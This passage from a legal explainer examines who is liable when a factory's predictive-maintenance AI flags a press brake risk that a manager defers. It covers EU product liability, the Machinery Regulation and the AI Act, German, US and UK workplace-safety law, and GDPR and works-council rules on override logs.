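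Article 4 already requires any factory that uses AI to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI with an awareness of its risks. Since July, the article has stated that employers need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. A sensible measure for the press would be to teach planners what the score means and which brake faults the sensors can't detect.

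### What changes for machine makers in January

Directive 2006/42/EC still governs new machinery in December 2026. The Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper on how the Omnibus affects Northern Ireland, where the Regulation will also apply. A press placed on the EU market before that date stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it.

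The Regulation expressly treats software as a safety component if a supplier sells it separately to perform a safety function and its failure would endanger people. The AI Act has its own definition, so software could qualify under one law and not the other.

Certain control systems with self-evolving behaviour must record data about their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. Logs of interventions and of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years. These requirements partly address Ståhl and Romani's complaint about missing records. But the Regulation provides for these logs so that authorities can check whether a machine complies, not so that an injured worker can bring a claim.

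A factory can also take on a manufacturer's duties by accident. Attaching a vibration sensor to the press is unlikely to have this effect, but connecting the model to the press's controls might, if it creates a new hazard that the original maker had not planned for and that requires new protective measures. The factory would then have to assess the modified press as a manufacturer would. An engineer should check whether this applies before letting software slow or restart a machine.

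### What the injured operator can claim from the makers

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. The person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The 1985 directive did not make clear whether software supplied on its own is a product. Directive 2024/2853 counts software and AI systems as products, even when the customer uses them over the internet.

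EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the new rules, and Germany's law takes effect that day (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). The operator's accident happened a few days earlier and involved products already on the market, so the old law applies. The old law would normally cover a press sold before that date even if the accident happened later. A major software update after 9 December might bring the software under the new law, but no court has ruled on which updates qualify.

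Under either law, the operator would have a weak claim against the software supplier, because the software gave a warning two days before the brake failed. The claim would be stronger if the software had shown a 2% risk when the evidence supported 15%, or if a bad update had hidden the alert. A missed failure wouldn't necessarily prove a defect, especially if the supplier had told the factory that the model misses one failure in ten.

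The press maker is more likely to face a claim if the brake was badly designed. Under the new directive, the maker can't reduce what it owes the operator by blaming the production manager's delay, although it may be able to recover some of the money from others. The operator's own fault can reduce the compensation.

The factory can't use the directive to recover its repair costs or lost production. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly states that companies selling AI agents will be liable without fault for injuries but not for lost money. The directive also excludes damage to property used only for work, so a claim for the damaged press would depend mainly on the supplier's contract.

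Advice from a person may fall outside the directive too. In a 2021 case about a newspaper's health column, the Court of Justice held that inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A supplier whose analysts study the readings and phone the factory might argue that it sells advice, not a product. No court appears to have decided how that ruling applies to a monitoring service that combines software with human judgement.

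### Getting hold of the evidence

An injured operator usually can't tell from outside whether a model was defective. Under the new directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows the defect or link is likely.

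For a maintenance model, relevant evidence could include test results, the version in use, the alert threshold and reports of earlier misses. However, these rules apply to the defendant in a product claim, which would be the press maker or software supplier. The factory holds the record of the manager's delay, and national law determines whether the operator can obtain it. The Commission proposed a separate directive that would have let courts order users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence, but abandoned it in 2025.

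### What the employer owes in Germany

The AI Act doesn't replace the employer's ordinary duties. Directive 2009/104/EC requires employers to maintain work equipment so that it stays safe throughout its working life. German law implements this duty, which applies whether employers rely on a person, scheduled checks or a model to find faults.

In Germany, statutory accident insurance compensates an injured operator. In return, the operator generally can't sue the employer or a colleague unless they caused the injury intentionally. But the insurer can try to recover its costs from someone who was grossly negligent, and prosecutors can investigate negligent injury. The alert is likely to be central evidence in both the insurer's claim and the criminal investigation.

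If the 15% risk is spread evenly over the week, waiting from Wednesday to Saturday carries a risk of about 6%. That might be reasonable to accept for a spare fan, but it is very hard to defend for a brake that protects someone's hand, especially when the factory could have stopped using the press until a technician had inspected it. Whether the delay amounts to gross negligence would depend on what the manager knew and what other protection the press had. No reported German judgment appears to settle how courts should treat a probability from a maintenance model.

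### The American rule on deficient equipment

The best-known American rule on this subject, 29 CFR 1910.119(j), concerns the mechanical integrity of equipment in hazardous chemical processes. It is part of a standard from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. The standard applies to sites with more than a set quantity of certain chemicals, so it would cover many large ammonia refrigeration systems in food factories but not normally a metal press.

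The rule covers pressure vessels, piping, relief systems, emergency shutdowns, controls and pumps. Employers must have written maintenance procedures, train their maintenance staff, and inspect and test equipment according to good engineering practice. They must record the date, inspector, equipment, method and result of each inspection.

When equipment is outside its acceptable limits, the employer must correct the deficiency before using it again, or correct it "in a safe and timely manner" while taking whatever steps are necessary to keep operation safe. If an ammonia pump exceeded its vibration limit, a manager could postpone the repair until Saturday to meet a production deadline only if there were adequate protection in the meantime, such as switching to a standby pump.

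A separate standard, 29 CFR 1910.217, covers many mechanical power presses, but not hydraulic ones. Employers must regularly inspect the presses it covers and complete any necessary maintenance or repair before anyone operates them. The standard has no exception for postponing a necessary repair until the weekend, but it leaves open whether a predicted 15% chance of failure makes a repair "necessary".

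### When an alert amounts to knowledge

To prove most violations, OSHA must show that the employer knew of the hazardous condition or could have known with reasonable diligence. A supervisor's knowledge usually counts as the company's. If the employer knowingly disregarded the law or was plainly indifferent to safety, OSHA can classify the violation as wilful, which raises the maximum fine tenfold.

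An alert is evidence of a risk, but it doesn't prove that the equipment is deficient. Under the chemical process rule, whether equipment is deficient depends on the acceptable limits in the plant's own safety information. The table's reading of that rule is reasonable but doesn't come from a court ruling.

| What the record contains | What the employer probably knew |
|---|---|
| An alert that nobody opened | Perhaps nothing, but it could have known of any fault that a reasonable check would have found |
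| A 15% prediction, with every reading within its limits | That it had good reason to inspect |
| A vibration reading above the written limit | That the equipment was deficient |
| An inspection that found a cracked part | That the equipment was deficient, and why |

A plant should therefore be careful how it defines limits in its safety information. If it defines any anomaly score above 0.8 as unacceptable, every such alert may become a deficiency it must correct, even though most alerts are false. It would be more accurate to set limits for physical measurements and treat the score as a trigger for inspection. However, an employer who never inspects after alerts will struggle to show reasonable diligence.

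No reported American decision appears to settle whether a machine-learning alert alone proves that an employer knew of a deficiency. An injured worker's lawyers would probably compare the alert to a technician's warning, and the employer would reply that most alerts turn out to be false. Both points have merit, but a strong reply to the employer is that a high false alarm rate can justify inspecting a machine before repairing it, not ignoring the alert.

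Hindsight makes the employer's position harder, because the court will concentrate on the alert that preceded the injury and not on the earlier false alarms. A record made at the time, showing the stated risk, the checks and the protection in place, is the best evidence that the decision was reasonable. The record can also prove that the decision was unreasonable, and an entry such as "Waiting for Saturday, operator still using press" would be very damaging.

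A company would be mistaken to go without a model or delete old alerts to reduce its legal risk. Without a model, it could still be liable for faults that ordinary inspections would have found, and deleting alerts after an accident could lead to penalties or persuade a court that the alerts were incriminating.

### Britain's stricter duty to maintain equipment

In Britain, an employer may breach its duty to maintain equipment even if it had no warning of a defect. Regulation 5 of the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 requires employers to keep work equipment "in efficient working order and in good repair". In *Stark v Post Office* (2000), a postman was thrown from his bicycle when part of its front brake broke. The Court of Appeal held the employer liable under an earlier regulation with the same wording, although no reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect.

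Proving a breach of this duty therefore does not require an alert. An alert matters more in deciding how serious the breach was and whether the worker receives compensation. For accidents since October 2013, a breach of the regulation no longer gives a worker an automatic right to damages, so the worker would normally have to prove negligence. A warning that the manager read and set aside would be strong evidence of negligence. If a company commits a safety offence because of a director's or senior manager's neglect, prosecutors can also charge that person.

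For mechanical power presses with a flywheel and clutch, the regulations require a competent person to inspect and test the guards and protection devices within the first four hours of each working period and after anyone changes the tools. A model's prediction that the brake is healthy doesn't replace this inspection.

The British regulator HSE says that existing health and safety law applies to AI, and it has not created separate rules for maintenance AI. It expects employers to assess any use of AI that affects health and safety, and to reduce the risks, including those from cyberattacks, as far as is reasonably practicable. For the press, that assessment should cover missed failures and ignored alerts as well as the brake itself. Employers can choose their own methods, but HSE's published position does not specify an acceptable miss rate.

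### Using override records to judge workers

The records a factory uses to explain its decisions can also be used to monitor its staff. An entry that names a planner is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The factory needs a lawful basis and a specific purpose for keeping it, must tell staff what that purpose is, and may not keep more than it needs. If the factory collects reasons for overrides to improve the model, it can't simply start using them to decide bonuses. Asking staff to consent is a poor solution because few employees feel free to refuse.

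The GDPR also restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. This restriction may still apply if a manager signs the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a score that ranks technicians by their overrides, though the court has not ruled on such a case.

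A German works council, the body elected to represent a workplace's employees, must also agree before the employer introduces or uses technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance (Works Constitution Act, section 87(1) no. 6). The Federal Labour Court interprets this to include any technology that can monitor employees, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. Maintenance software that logs who closed each alert will usually qualify. If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

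In 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees using ChatGPT through their own browser accounts, partly because the employer couldn't see what they did in those accounts. A factory's override log is different because the employer keeps and reads it.

An agreement with the works council must also comply with the GDPR's general requirements, as the Court of Justice confirmed in December 2024. But a data protection breach doesn't always prevent an employer from using a record in court. In a 2023 case about open video surveillance, the Federal Labour Court allowed footage as evidence of deliberate misconduct even if the surveillance had not fully complied with data protection law. A court may therefore admit a record showing that a planner falsified an inspection, but the ruling gives employers little support for searching months of logs to find people who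 reject many alerts.

Scoring staff could also change how the AI Act classifies the software. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to allocate tasks according to individual behaviour or traits. A simple log of decisions is unlikely to qualify. But if an engineer trains the model to give less weight to rejections from technicians who have often been wrong, the model is evaluating people as well as machines. If that is part of its intended purpose, it may be high-risk from December 2027. The usual exemption for minor tasks wouldn't apply, because the European Commission's draft excludes systems that profile people, which includes using personal data to assess their performance or reliability. Articles 14 and 26 would then apply, although they might not have if the system had assessed only machines.

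EU law gives some protection to people who stop a machine. Under the 1989 framework directive on workplace safety, a worker who faces serious and imminent danger and can't reach a superior must be able to take appropriate action. The employer may not penalise the worker for it unless the worker was careless or negligent. An operator who hears the press brake slipping would have a good case for protection. It is less clear whether a 15% risk over a week is "imminent", so a factory should guarantee in its own rules that nobody will be penalised for stopping a dangerous machine after an alert.

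Data protection can also conflict with the need to keep evidence. Injury claims may arrive years after an accident, while the GDPR requires the factory to delete or anonymise personal data it no longer needs. The factory can keep the prediction, decision and inspection result for longer, store the names separately, and allow access to them only for accident investigations and legal claims. In Germany, the agreement with the works council should set the retention periods, name who can open the records, and prohibit rankings of individual staff.
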